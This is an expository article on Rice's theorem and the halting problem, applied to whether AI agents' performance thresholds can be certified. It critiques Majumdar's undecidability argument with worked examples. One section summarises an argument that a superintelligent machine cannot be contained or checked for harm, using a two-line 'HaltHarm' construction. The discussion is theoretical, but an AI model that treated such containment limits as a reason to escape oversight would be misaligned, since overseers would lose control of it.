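# Rice's theorem and the undecidability of performance thresholds for general agents

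## Programs, decision procedures and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Henry Gordon Rice worked it out in a doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The theorem concerns questions about what a computer program does, such as whether it ever outputs the number 1, or whether it computes squares. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

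The theorem matters for artificial intelligence because an AI agent is also a program, which receives observations from a task and returns actions. People who build or regulate agents want to know whether an agent is good enough. One precise definition of "good enough" is a performance threshold, which requires the agent's average score over a range of tasks to be high enough and the chance of a very bad score to be small enough. Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that no computable procedure can always determine correctly from an agent's description whether the agent meets such a threshold. The last step of the argument is Rice's theorem, in the form "any nontrivial semantic property of partial computable functions is undecidable". The argument depends on the exact meaning of each term in that statement.

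### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a finite text in some fixed programming language. The choice of language does not affect the theory, since any general-purpose language can simulate any other. Because the texts are finite, one can list them all, shortest first, and number them. A program can therefore take another program as its input, as a compiler does.

Give a program p an input x, and one of two things happens. Either p stops after finitely many steps with an output, or it runs forever. So p computes a partial function, a rule that assigns an output to some inputs and possibly nothing to others. At the extreme is a program that loops forever whatever its input. It computes the function that is defined nowhere, and useless as it is, it does a lot of the work in the proof of Rice's theorem. (These programs have no limit on memory or running time, which is an idealisation.)

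Every computable function has infinitely many programs. One can pad any program for it with steps that add a number and then subtract it again, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Running p settles this only if p halts. If p is still running after a billion steps, it may or may not halt later. Programs that raise this difficulty are easy to write. For any equation, a program can try whole-number values for the unknowns one after another and stop when it finds a solution. A general method for the halting problem would therefore determine whether each such equation has a whole-number solution.

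No general method can decide whether a program p halts on an input x. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, give roughly the following proof. Suppose a procedure H takes any p and x, always stops, and correctly returns yes if p halts on x and no otherwise. Then one could write a program q that uses H as a subroutine. On input p, q runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. q then loops forever if H returns yes and stops at once if H returns no.

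If q halts when run on its own text, then H returned yes, so q went into the loop and did not halt. If q does not halt, then H returned no, so q stopped. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with programs down the side and their texts along the top, the diagonal shows what each program does on its own text. On each program's text, q does the opposite of what that program does, so q differs from every program in the table, which is impossible because the table lists all programs, including q.

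Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu did not find that result there. Turing's machines are designed to run forever, and the paper never uses the word "halt". They found the self-referential argument in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Lucas (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *The origins of the halting problem*. Turing did prove that no procedure can decide whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give him qualified credit.

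### Decidable, semi-decidable, and reductions

A property of programs is decidable if some procedure halts on every program and correctly returns yes or no. It is semi-decidable if some procedure returns yes for exactly the programs that have the property, and may run forever on the others. Halting on a given input is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and return yes if it halts.

Whether a program outputs 1 on at least one input is also semi-decidable. The search has to interleave the inputs, because the program may run forever on the first one. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. The search finds a 1 if the program ever outputs one, and otherwise it never ends.

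Emil Post pointed out in 1944 that a property is decidable exactly when both the property and its negation are semi-decidable, because if the two searches are run side by side, one of them has to stop. Running forever is therefore not semi-decidable, since otherwise the halting problem would be decidable.

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable function f such that the answer to A on x is yes exactly when the answer to B on f(x) is yes. Anyone who could decide B could then decide A by computing f(x) and deciding B on the result. So if A is undecidable, B is too, and if A is not semi-decidable, neither is B. To show that a new problem is undecidable, one therefore reduces a known undecidable problem to it, a direction that is easy to get backwards.

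For instance, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts on input 0. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. The new program halts on 0 exactly when p halts on x. We can write it whether or not p halts on x, because writing it doesn't require running p.

### Counting "there is" and "for all"

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski, in work that began in the 1940s, sorted them by the logical form of their definitions. The starting point is a statement that one can check, such as "p halts on y within s steps": run p for s steps and look. In front of such statements one puts "there is" and "for all", ranging over whole numbers, and counts how often the two alternate. The first four levels of this arithmetical hierarchy, with an example of each, are:

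| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is | p halts on its own text: there is an s such that p halts there within s steps |
| Π1 | for all | p runs forever on its own text: for all s, p has not halted there within s steps |
| Σ2 | there is, for all | p halts on only finitely many inputs: there is a bound u such that, for all inputs y above u and all s, p has not halted on y within s steps |
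| Π2 | for all, there is | p halts on every input: for all y there is an s such that p halts on y within s steps |

The Σ1 properties are exactly the semi-decidable ones, and the Π1 properties are their negations. The two second-level examples are not semi-decidable, and neither are their negations. Even a program with access to the correct answer to every halting question could not decide them. Kleene proved in 1943 that the levels continue without end, each containing properties that no lower level contains. "Undecidable" is therefore a rather coarse classification, and it is worth identifying which level a given property belongs to.

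### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem concerns properties of programs that are both semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has "or" instead of "and" in the definition of non-trivial, which must be a slip, since every property would then count as non-trivial and the theorem would be false.

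> By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property P of programs is undecidable. This means that no procedure takes the text of an arbitrary program, always stops, and returns yes exactly when the program has P.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) start from a humble instance, the function that adds 1 to a number. Infinitely many programs compute it, and no procedure can sort them from the rest. Rice's own version is about the sets of numbers that programs list, where modern accounts speak of functions. (A conjecture in the same paper, about which properties are semi-decidable, grew into what is now the Rice–Shapiro theorem.)

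The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out in a few lines, is a reduction from the halting problem. Let N be the program that loops forever on every input, and suppose for now that N lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program has it. Pick one and call it g. Given any p and x, write a new program t with these instructions:

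1. On input y, put y aside and simulate p on x.
2. If the simulation ever finishes, run g on y and return whatever g returns.

If p halts on x, then t finishes its first step on every input and then does what g does. It is slower than g but computes the same partial function, so t has P because P is semantic. If p does not halt on x, then t never finishes its first step on any input y, so it computes the same function as N and lacks P. Hence t has P exactly when p halts on x, and a procedure that decided P would decide the halting problem.

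If N has P instead, we pick a g that lacks P and build t in the same way. Then t lacks P exactly when p halts on x, which leads to the same contradiction.

The proof uses non-triviality to obtain g, and semanticity to conclude that a program computing the same function as g has P. It also assumes, less obviously, that t is one of the programs the procedure has to judge. If p never halts, t never answers, so t cannot belong to a class that contains only programs that always halt. A Rice-like theorem for such a class needs its own proof.

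The two cases also give a stronger version of the theorem, which Hemaspaandra and Rothe state in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. In this version, either the halting problem or its complement reduces to the question of whether a program has P. If N lacks P, no procedure can confirm the lack of P in every program that lacks it, and if N has P, no procedure can confirm P in every program that has it.

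Another proof does not use N. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Suppose D decides P, and let g be a program with P and b a program without it. Let r be a program that runs D on r's own text. If D returns yes, r behaves like b, and if D returns no, r behaves like g. Either way, D is wrong about r. This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem, with P in place of halting.

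*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) likewise makes no assumption about whether N has P. It requires two explicit programs, one with the property and one without, and this requirement can't be met while no program is yet known to have the property.

### Which questions the theorem covers

Searching a program's text is enough to decide whether it contains an if-statement. Rice's theorem does not apply to this property because the property is not semantic. One can add an if-statement that does nothing to any program without changing the function it computes.

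Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which can be decided by running the program for seven steps. This property is not semantic either, since two programs with the same outputs may take different numbers of steps.

Whether a program ever outputs 1 is undecidable. Two programs that compute the same function either both output 1 on some input or both never do, so the property is semantic. Some programs have it and others don't, so it is also non-trivial, and Rice's theorem applies. The interleaved search still finds every program that outputs 1, but no method can do this and also stop with a correct "no" for every program that doesn't.

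A question can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Grinnell College's course handout *Rice's Theorem* (2022) gives the undecidable example of whether a machine ever writes a 0 on its tape. The theorem does not apply because this is a property of the machine itself, since two machines can produce the same output on every input even if only one of them ever writes a 0.

What Rice's theorem covers depends on what counts as a program's behaviour. Hemaspaandra and Rothe state the theorem for the set of inputs that a machine accepts. On that reading, a machine that rejects an input behaves the same as one that runs forever on it, so the theorem does not cover the property "there is some input on which it never halts". If behaviour means the partial function that the machine computes, a missing answer is part of the behaviour, and the theorem does cover that property. Applying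 the theorem therefore requires first deciding when two programs count as doing the same thing.

### One program and all programs

Rice wrote that there is no effective general method for getting any information at all about a set from a program that lists it. People who cite the theorem tend to forget his next sentence, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it has no consequences for any individual program. For example, anyone can prove in one line that a program whose only instruction is to output 1 does so. Longer programs may need longer proofs, and people do find them. The question about one fixed program is always decidable, though not in a helpful way. If one procedure always returns yes and another always returns no, one of them is right about that program, even if nobody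 knows which. The question is also decidable for any finite collection of programs, because a procedure can look up the correct answers in a table. Undecidability only arises when the procedure must handle infinitely many programs.

Rice's theorem applies only to nontrivial properties, which some programs have and others lack. It therefore cannot be used to show that no agent meets a given standard, because that conclusion would contradict one of the theorem's hypotheses.

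Rice's theorem also does not establish how often a procedure must fail. Any procedure that always stops with a yes or a no must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because finitely many mistakes could be corrected with a table, giving a procedure that the theorem rules out. Mistakes may still be rare among the programs people actually write. The proof relies on unusual programs that simulate an unrelated machine before starting their own task. A procedure can also avoid mistakes if it is allowed to return "don't know".

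## Performance thresholds and whether they are semantic properties

Rice's theorem applies to a performance threshold only if the threshold is a semantic property. The simplest thresholds are semantic, because an agent's score depends on what the agent does and the scoring formula does not refer to its source code. *The Relativity of AGI* gives a three-sentence proof that performance thresholds are semantic in general. Whether the proof holds for more complex thresholds depends on what counts as behaviour, and time limits are a particular problem.

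### Tasks, scores and budgets

Majumdar defines a task as a pair τ = (E, U). The environment E gives the probability of each possible next observation after any sequence of observations and actions. The utility function U takes the complete record of an episode and returns a number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent A takes the record so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Agent and environment take turns until the episode ends, and the resulting record is called the interaction history.

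*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates a very similar set-up with a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. The agent keeps the coins after a correct guess and gets nothing after a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess 1 every time, which is right in half the rounds.

The score Π(τ, A; B) is the expected value of U over the histories that A and E can produce. If U is the fraction of rounds won in the coin game, an agent that always guesses 1 has a score of 0.5.

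The B in the formula is a resource budget, a list of limits on computation, memory, the number of samples or episodes, wall-clock time, and calls to external tools such as a search engine. The definition of the score requires A to respect B. Majumdar also allows versions of Π that subtract penalties, such as one for the cost of tool calls.

U takes a complete record, but an agent that runs forever without choosing its next action never completes one. For the definition to cover every program, such an episode still needs a score, and the simplest convention is 0.

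### Mean conditions and tail conditions

A task distribution μ gives each task a probability. Majumdar's average functional is the mean score over this distribution:

> G_μ(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

A mean condition requires this number to be at least some threshold θ.

A high mean can hide very poor results on some tasks, so Majumdar's first axiom for artificial general intelligence (AGI), called breadth or G1, concerns the share of tasks on which the agent does well:

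> P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ_br) ≥ 1 − δ_br

G1 is equivalent to requiring that the probability of a score below θ_br is at most δ_br, so it is a tail condition. The paper also defines a quantile functional, G_μ,δ(A; B), which is the highest score that the agent reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. An agent satisfies G1 exactly when its quantile functional at δ_br is at least θ_br.

An appendix combines the two kinds of condition into one predicate:

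> E[f(Π(τ, A; B))] ≥ θ and P(Π(τ, A; B) < θ′) ≤ δ

The choice of f determines how scores are counted. If f(x) = x, the left half is the ordinary mean condition. If f is 1 for scores of at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the left half is a requirement on the pass rate.

Suppose there are four tasks, and two agents X and Y with these scores:

| Task | Probability | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
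| 1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The mean for X is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.80. For Y it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.86. X scores below 0.5 only on task 4, which has probability 5%. Y scores below 0.5 on tasks 3 and 4, which together have probability 20%. The agents therefore meet different thresholds:

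| Requirement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at least 0.75 | yes | yes |
| Mean at least 0.85 | no | yes |
| At most 10% of probability below 0.5 | yes | no |
| At most 1% of probability below 0.2 | no | yes |
| Mean at least 0.75, and at most 10% below 0.5 | yes | no |
| Mean at least 0.85, and at most 10% below 0.5 | no | no |

Y has the better mean, but which agent has the better tail depends on δ. With δ = 0.01, the quantile functional is 0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y. With δ = 0.1 it is 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, and with δ = 0.2 it is 0.8 for X and 1 for Y. Anyone who sets a tail condition has to choose both θ′ and δ, and both choices can affect which agents meet it.

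Mean and tail conditions constrain each other only loosely. If the mean score is at least θ, the average shortfall from a perfect score is at most 1 − θ. Each task that scores below θ′ has a shortfall of more than 1 − θ′, so these tasks have a total probability of at most (1 − θ)/(1 − θ′). A mean of 0.95 therefore still allows tasks scoring below 0.5 to have a total probability of nearly 10%. Conversely, an agent that scores below θ′ with probability at most δ has a mean of at least θ′(1 − δ), which is only 0.45 for θ′ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

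An agent can meet the tail condition and still fail in many of its runs, because Π is already an average over the randomness within a task. Suppose that an agent scores 1 in 80% of its runs on every task, and 0 in the other 20%. Then Π is 0.8 on every task. No task falls below 0.5, so the agent meets the tail condition at that level for every δ, even though one run in five is a complete failure. To limit the number of bad runs, one has to treat each possible outcome of the random draws as a separate task.

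All these verdicts depend on the distribution μ, and Majumdar proves separately that a shift in μ can overturn them. The full definition of AGI adds eight axioms to breadth: adaptivity, transfer, compositionality, robustness, autonomy, tool use, calibration and adherence to constraints.

### Universal intelligence, an earlier weighted average

The idea of judging an agent by a weighted average over many environments is older. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent A as

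> Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(A, e), summed over environments e

V(A, e) is the total reward that A can expect in environment e. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. (The weights add up to less than 1, so Υ is strictly a weighted sum. Dividing by the total would turn it into an average and leave every comparison between agents unchanged.)

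Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low Υ. It does extremely well in one environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards has a higher Υ, because it can exploit basic regularities almost anywhere.

Requiring Υ(A) ≥ θ is a mean condition, with the environments as tasks and the powers of 2 as the task distribution. Majumdar leaves the choice of distribution open but insists that anyone who calls an agent general must state it. Legg and Hutter wanted a single distribution for all agents, but concede that they did not entirely get one, because changing the reference machine can change which of two agents has the higher Υ.

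Υ is not computable because its weights depend on K, which no program computes. This would remain true even if someone knew exactly how much reward the agent gets in each environment. The problem is separate from Majumdar's undecidability theorem, which concerns what one can work out from the agent's program.

The formula for Υ places no limits on how the agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to behavioural tests of intelligence by describing a machine that passes the Turing test using only a gigantic table of questions and answers. Legg and Hutter reply that if the table does well in a wide range of environments, it has a high Υ, however inefficient it is. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and object to definitions of intelligence that require efficiency. Legg and Hutter also cite R. R. Gudwin, who disagrees with relying on black-box testing alone and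 would examine a system's architecture as well.

A threshold on Υ is a semantic property because two agents that always choose the same actions have the same Υ, even if one of them takes a thousand years over each move. A definition with a resource budget must also take computation time into account.

### When two agents behave the same way

Majumdar calls a property of agents semantic if it never separates two agents that produce the same probability distribution over interaction histories on every task, under the same budget. Lemma 7.1 of the paper states that the AGI predicate is semantic in this sense. For the breadth axiom, the proof goes as follows:

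1. Let A and A′ be two agents with the same distribution over histories on every task.
2. U depends only on the history, so its expected value is the same for both agents. Hence they have the same score Π on each task.
3. The set of tasks with a score of at least θ_br is therefore the same for both, and so is its probability under μ.
4. So either both agents satisfy G1 or neither does.

If the scores agree on every task, the mean of f(Π) and the probability of a score below θ′ must agree too. Any combination of such conditions using "and", "or" and "not" then has the same truth value. So the lemma holds for the combined predicate as well as G1, as long as Π is an expected value of U.

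Rice's theorem uses a different notion of sameness, under which two programs are equivalent if they compute the same partial function. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) call this Rice's equivalence in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*. For an agent, the function takes the history so far and returns the next action. If the agent makes random choices, the function also takes a supply of random bits.

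Programs that compute the same function produce the same histories, but the converse is false. One agent might toss a fair coin and turn left on heads, while another turns left on tails. They compute different functions of the coin toss but have the same distribution over histories. Two agents may also differ only in how they would respond to an observation that no task produces.

The lemma still holds despite these differences. Programs that compute the same function always have the same histories, so a property that treats agents with the same histories alike must also treat those programs alike. Without a budget, G1 and the combined predicate are therefore semantic in Rice's sense too. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) take the same view of a wider class of scores in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They call a score extensional if it depends only on the partial function that a program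 computes. Their examples include the expected reward in a random environment over a fixed number of rounds and the success rate on a benchmark.

Whether a property is semantic also depends on what counts as output. Consider a program that opens a safe and then returns 0, and another that just returns 0. If only the returned value counts, they compute the same function, and "never opens the safe" is not a semantic property. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) avoids this by treating two programs as equivalent if, on every input, they perform the same visible operations in the same order and then return the same answer, if they return one at all. Opening the safe is a visible operation, so the two programs are no longer equivalent, and "never opens the safe" becomes a semantic property. Interaction histories work in much the same way, since they contain every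 action the agent takes, not just the last one.

Pérez-Acle's observer cannot see the program's internal steps or a clock, and cannot tell a program that has stopped without an answer from one that is still running. These limits are reasonable for a rule about opening safes, but a resource budget concerns the steps and time that the observer cannot see.

### Time and memory limits

Moser and colleagues use a simple score to study time limits. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. This score is extensional. They then add a time limit, so that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps.

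Let p be a program that outputs 1 immediately, and let q idle for T + 1 steps before outputting 1. Both compute the same function and score 1 without the limit, but with the limit p still scores 1 while q scores 0. The limited score is therefore not a property of the function, and a threshold on it is not semantic in Rice's sense. The same is true for any larger T, because one can always write a program that idles for longer.

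Limits on memory have the same effect. A program can fill a gigabyte with zeros before it adds two numbers and still return the same sum as a program that simply adds them. If Π penalizes computation, two agents with identical histories can have different scores, and step 2 of the proof fails. Penalizing tool calls raises the same problem unless the history records the calls.

*The Relativity of AGI* uses the budget in two different ways. In the main text, only agents that respect the budget, which the paper calls admissible, belong to the class in question. The lemma holds for any two agents in this class, because neither ever exceeds the limits, so equal histories give equal scores. But membership in the class now depends on speed, since adding a long enough delay to an admissible agent produces an inadmissible one that computes the same function.

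In an appendix, Majumdar treats the budget as a cut-off and assigns to each agent A a function f_A, which takes a task description and a supply of random bits. This function returns the resulting history if the interaction finishes within the limits, and is otherwise undefined. The threshold then depends only on f_A, more or less by construction. However, f_A covers only the behaviour that fits within the cut-off, so it is not the function that the agent's program computes, and two programs that compute the same function can differ in f_A. For example, a cut-off at T steps keeps the output of program p but removes that of q.

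On either reading, the lemma uses "semantic" differently from Rice's theorem, because in the lemma the budget can separate programs that Rice's theorem treats as equivalent.

One could argue that speed is part of how an agent behaves, since customers notice it. Baldan and colleagues generalize this idea by defining extensionality relative to any chosen equivalence relation between programs. A property is extensional for a relation if any two equivalent programs either both have it or both lack it. Rice's equivalence requires only that two programs compute the same function, while a finer relation could also require similar running times. The finer the relation, the more properties are extensional for it.

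Showing that a threshold is semantic for some equivalence relation does not prove that it is undecidable. Under the finest relation, each program is equivalent only to itself, so every property is semantic, even the decidable property of containing an if-statement. The argument also needs a version of Rice's theorem for the same relation.

Andrea Asperti proved one such version, in which two programs count as equivalent if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate as the inputs get longer. Baldan and colleagues generalise it to other equivalence relations that satisfy certain conditions, including that some universal program can simulate every other program while preserving the features that the relation takes into account.

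Asperti's version does not cover a fixed limit of T steps. Adding T + 1 steps on every input does not change the growth rate, so p and q are still equivalent under Asperti's relation, but they still receive different scores under the limit.

The statement "this program runs in quadratic time" is not semantic, because a slower program may compute the same function. It is easily confused with "some program computes this function in quadratic time", which is semantic because it depends only on the function. As Baldan and colleagues note, the standard complexity classes consist of functions, so membership in them is also semantic. A budget for an agent is not semantic, because it applies to the particular program that someone deploys.

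### Transfer, adaptivity and the remaining axioms

Lemma 7.1 is about the whole bundle of nine axioms, and some of these cause difficulties that have nothing to do with step counts.

The transfer axiom requires past experience to help the agent with new tasks. It compares A_pre, the agent after a fixed number of practice tasks drawn from μ, with A_scratch, which has the same architecture but has had no practice. The mean score of A_pre must exceed that of A_scratch by at least θ_tr. Two finished agents can choose the same actions in every situation, both with a mean score of 0.8, and still differ on this axiom. For example, one could be a neural network that had a mean of 0.2 before its practice, and the other a hand-written program that had a mean of 0.8 from the start. If θ_tr is 0.1, the network satisfies the axiom and the program does not. Testing the behavior of the finished agents cannot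 reveal this difference, because it lies in their histories.

A property that compares two agents can still be extensional. Moser and colleagues study the relation "q has a higher score than p" and point out that it becomes an extensional property of q once p is fixed. The transfer axiom has no fixed p, because it compares each agent with that agent's own untrained version, and two agents that behave identically today may have started from very different untrained versions.

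The axiom can be made semantic if A stands for the whole learning program in its initial state. A_scratch is then the program in that state, and A_pre is the same program after it has worked through the practice tasks. The program's behavior over a sequence of tasks determines both scores. But the lemma's definition compares histories on single tasks, so one would have to extend it to histories that span many tasks. A certifier would also have to receive the learning program, not just the finished agent.

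The adaptivity axiom requires that after N_ad updates within a task, the agent reaches a score of θ_ad with probability at least 1 − δ_ad. Suppose that each coin in the coin game lands heads 90% of the time. One agent always guesses 1. Another also starts with 1, but counts the heads and switches to 2 once the bias is clear. The switch raises its chance of a correct guess from 18%, the probability of exactly one head, to 81%, the probability of two.

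In the first round both agents guess 1. If "behaviour" means only what an agent would do at that moment, they behave alike, and adaptivity is not semantic, because it depends on how each agent will update. If "behaviour" covers the entire episode, the agents differ in their later guesses, and adaptivity is semantic. Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent supports theSecond reading, because it treats the agent as a function of the complete history. Learning is then just the way the agent's later actions depend on its earlier observations.

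Whether adaptivity is semantic also depends on what counts as an update. Majumdar interprets N_ad as a budget of interactions or samples, which an observer can count. If N_ad instead counted changes to the agent's internal parameters, adaptivity would again fail to be semantic, because two programs can make exactly the same guesses while one adjusts its parameters after every round and the other stores the full record and recomputes each guess from it.

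Several other axioms need a clause added to the definition of behaviour. Tool use compares an agent's scores with and without access to external tools, so equivalent agents must match in both conditions. Compositionality concerns combined tasks, such as one task followed by another, and allows a larger budget for them. Two agents may give the same answers up to the original cut-off but different ones with more time, so equivalent agents must match under both budgets. Calibration depends on the agent's stated confidence in its own success, so this must count as an output. Adherence to constraints is semantic if the history shows every violation, but not if the constraint is on the agent's internal computation. Robustness and autonomy involve only the agent's scores on further tasks from the same family, and cause no new difficulty.

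At least two of the variants in Majumdar's appendix on alternative axioms lack the form of the combined predicate, although Majumdar claims that all of them have it and infers that they are all semantic. One weakens adaptivity to the requirement that an agent's expected score does not fall as it updates, and another limits how much an agent may gain from transfer. Each compares the scores of two versions of an agent, whereas the combined predicate contains the score of only one. These variants may well be semantic if behaviour is defined broadly enough, but the definition would have to cover earlier and later versions of the agent, as it must for the original axioms.

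## The argument from Rice's theorem, premise by premise

An ordinary mean or tail condition is semantic as long as the score doesn't depend on a step limit, so it satisfies one hypothesis of Rice's theorem. The theorem also assumes a certifier that must judge every program. Earlier work on dangerous AI considered every program, but Majumdar's theorem is about agents that stay within a budget, and the proof fails for those agents.

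### Will this program cause harm?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether people could check a superintelligent machine before letting it act. They split the job into two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, the state of the world as the machine receives it. Control(R, D) lets R run on D only if the answer is no.

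Their proof that no program can compute Harm is short. Suppose the programming language has an instruction HarmHumans(), which does its damage in finite time. The program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, and does the following:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. If that run finishes, execute HarmHumans().

HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.

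HaltHarm is a single fixed program of two lines, yet no general method can tell which of its inputs lead to harm. A performance threshold, by contrast, averages over all the tasks, so for a fixed agent there is only one yes-or-no question, and a single question is always decidable. A problem about thresholds can be undecidable only if the agent varies.

To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine on every input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that a machine able to run arbitrary programs need not do so, and that its designers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can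 also carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and those reasons make them partly predictable.

CSER is right that the ability to run any program does not make a machine's behaviour undecidable, but this reply is weaker for a system that accepts programs from its users. A coding agent that runs whatever script it receives is similar to HaltHarm, and its designers can't fix that by writing the agent itself transparently. They would have to restrict the scripts or limit how long they run.

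Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and suggest that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, omitting the word "semantic". In that form it is false, because having exactly 100 states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* includes "semantic", but its corollary is about a single system, "a Turing-complete AGI", and Rice's theorem has no consequence for any single system.

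### Majumdar's three premises

*The Relativity of AGI* contains a more careful version of the argument, as Theorem 7.1. Here a certifier is a procedure that takes the description of any admissible agent, meaning any agent that respects the budget B, and always stops with 1 or 0. According to the theorem, no computable certifier returns 1 for exactly those admissible agents that satisfy the AGI predicate. The argument has three premises:

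1. The predicate is semantic (Lemma 7.1).
2. Some admissible agent satisfies the predicate, and another does not.
3. Admissible agents correspond to the partial computable functions, so Rice's theorem applies to them (Lemmas 12.3 and 12.4).

The first premise holds for mean and tail conditions if "behaviour" means what an agent does within the budget. Rice's theorem uses a different notion of behaviour, so the third premise has to connect the two.

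Majumdar assumes the second premise without proving it. The premise is hardly controversial for a mean condition with a moderate threshold, but for the full set of nine axioms it depends on the constants. Suppose the breadth axiom requires a score of at least 0.95 with probability at least 0.99. The agent's mean score is then at least 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. The tool-use axiom requires that access to tools raise the mean by at least θ_tr, the same constant as in the transfer axiom. If θ_tr is 0.1, the mean with tools would have to be at least 1.0405, but no score exceeds 1. No agent can satisfy both axioms, so a certifier that always returns 0 is correct. The theorem therefore does not apply to some choices of constants, including some that look reasonable at first. A fixed required gain is also an odd condition for strong agents, because they have little room to improve.

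The argument fails at its third premise. Lemma 12.3 shows that every admissible agent defines a partial computable function that takes a task description and some random bits and returns the resulting history. Lemma 12.4 then applies Rice's theorem "directly". But the theorem also requires the converse, that every partial computable function comes from some agent in the class. Otherwise the proof may construct a program that the certifier doesn't have to judge.

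A small class of programs shows why the converse matters. Take all programs that consist of the single instruction "output n", for some whole number n. Each computes a partial computable function, so the analogue of Lemma 12.3 holds. Whether the output is even is a semantic property that some of these programs have and others don't, but it is decidable by checking the last digit of n.

The same is true of richer classes. A primitive recursive function is one that some program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs always stop, so one can decide whether a given one returns 0 on input 7 by running it, even though this property is semantic and non-trivial. Matos (2016) remarks in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for these functions, although many questions about them remain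 undecidable. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) proves a replacement for them and for similar classes, under which many non-trivial properties are decidable.

### Four tasks and a step limit

A step budget can make a performance threshold decidable. Suppose there are four tasks, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The environments and the scoring are deterministic and easy to simulate. The agent may take at most a million steps on each task, and it scores 0 on any task it has not finished by then. The threshold is a mean score of 0.75.

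A certifier for this threshold can work as follows:

1. Run the agent on each of the four tasks, and stop each run after a million steps.
2. Compute the four scores, multiply each by the probability of its task, and add them up.
3. Return 1 if the sum is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent scores 1 on the first two tasks, is still computing when its time runs out on the third, and scores 0.2 on the fourth. Its mean is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.81, so the certifier returns 1. The third task scores 0 whether the agent would have solved it after another ten steps or run forever, so the certifier does not have to determine which.

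This certifier always stops and is always right, yet all of Majumdar's assumptions hold. The tasks have finite descriptions, and a computer can simulate the interaction. The threshold depends only on what the agent does within the budget. It is also non-trivial, because an agent that solves every task in time meets it and one that quickly gives a worthless answer to every task does not. The example therefore refutes both Lemma 12.4, which states that every non-trivial semantic predicate on admissible agents is undecidable, and the appendix's extension of Theorem 7.1 to all combined predicates.

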